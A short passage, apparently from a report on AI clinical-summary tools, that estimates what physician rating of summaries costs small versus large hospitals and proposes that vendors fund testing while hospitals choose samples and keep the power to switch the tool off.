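Repeated rating costs small hospitals more per summary. The invented plan needs 100 ratings a quarter, 60 of new summaries and 40 of anchors. At Liao and Chen's price of $50 for ten minutes of a physician's time, one rater would cost about $22,000 a year. That is 18 cents per summary for a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month, but about $6 for one that produces 300. The small hospital can't save much by rating fewer, because the results of each round would then be less precise.

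A reasonable arrangement would be for the vendor to pay for tests of each new version and contribute to the cost of re-rating through the price of the product. The hospital would choose the sample, have its own or independent physicians rate it, and keep the power to switch the tool off. Vendors would probably pass the cost on to their customers, but a charge based on use would spread it more evenly than if every hospital paid for its own panel.
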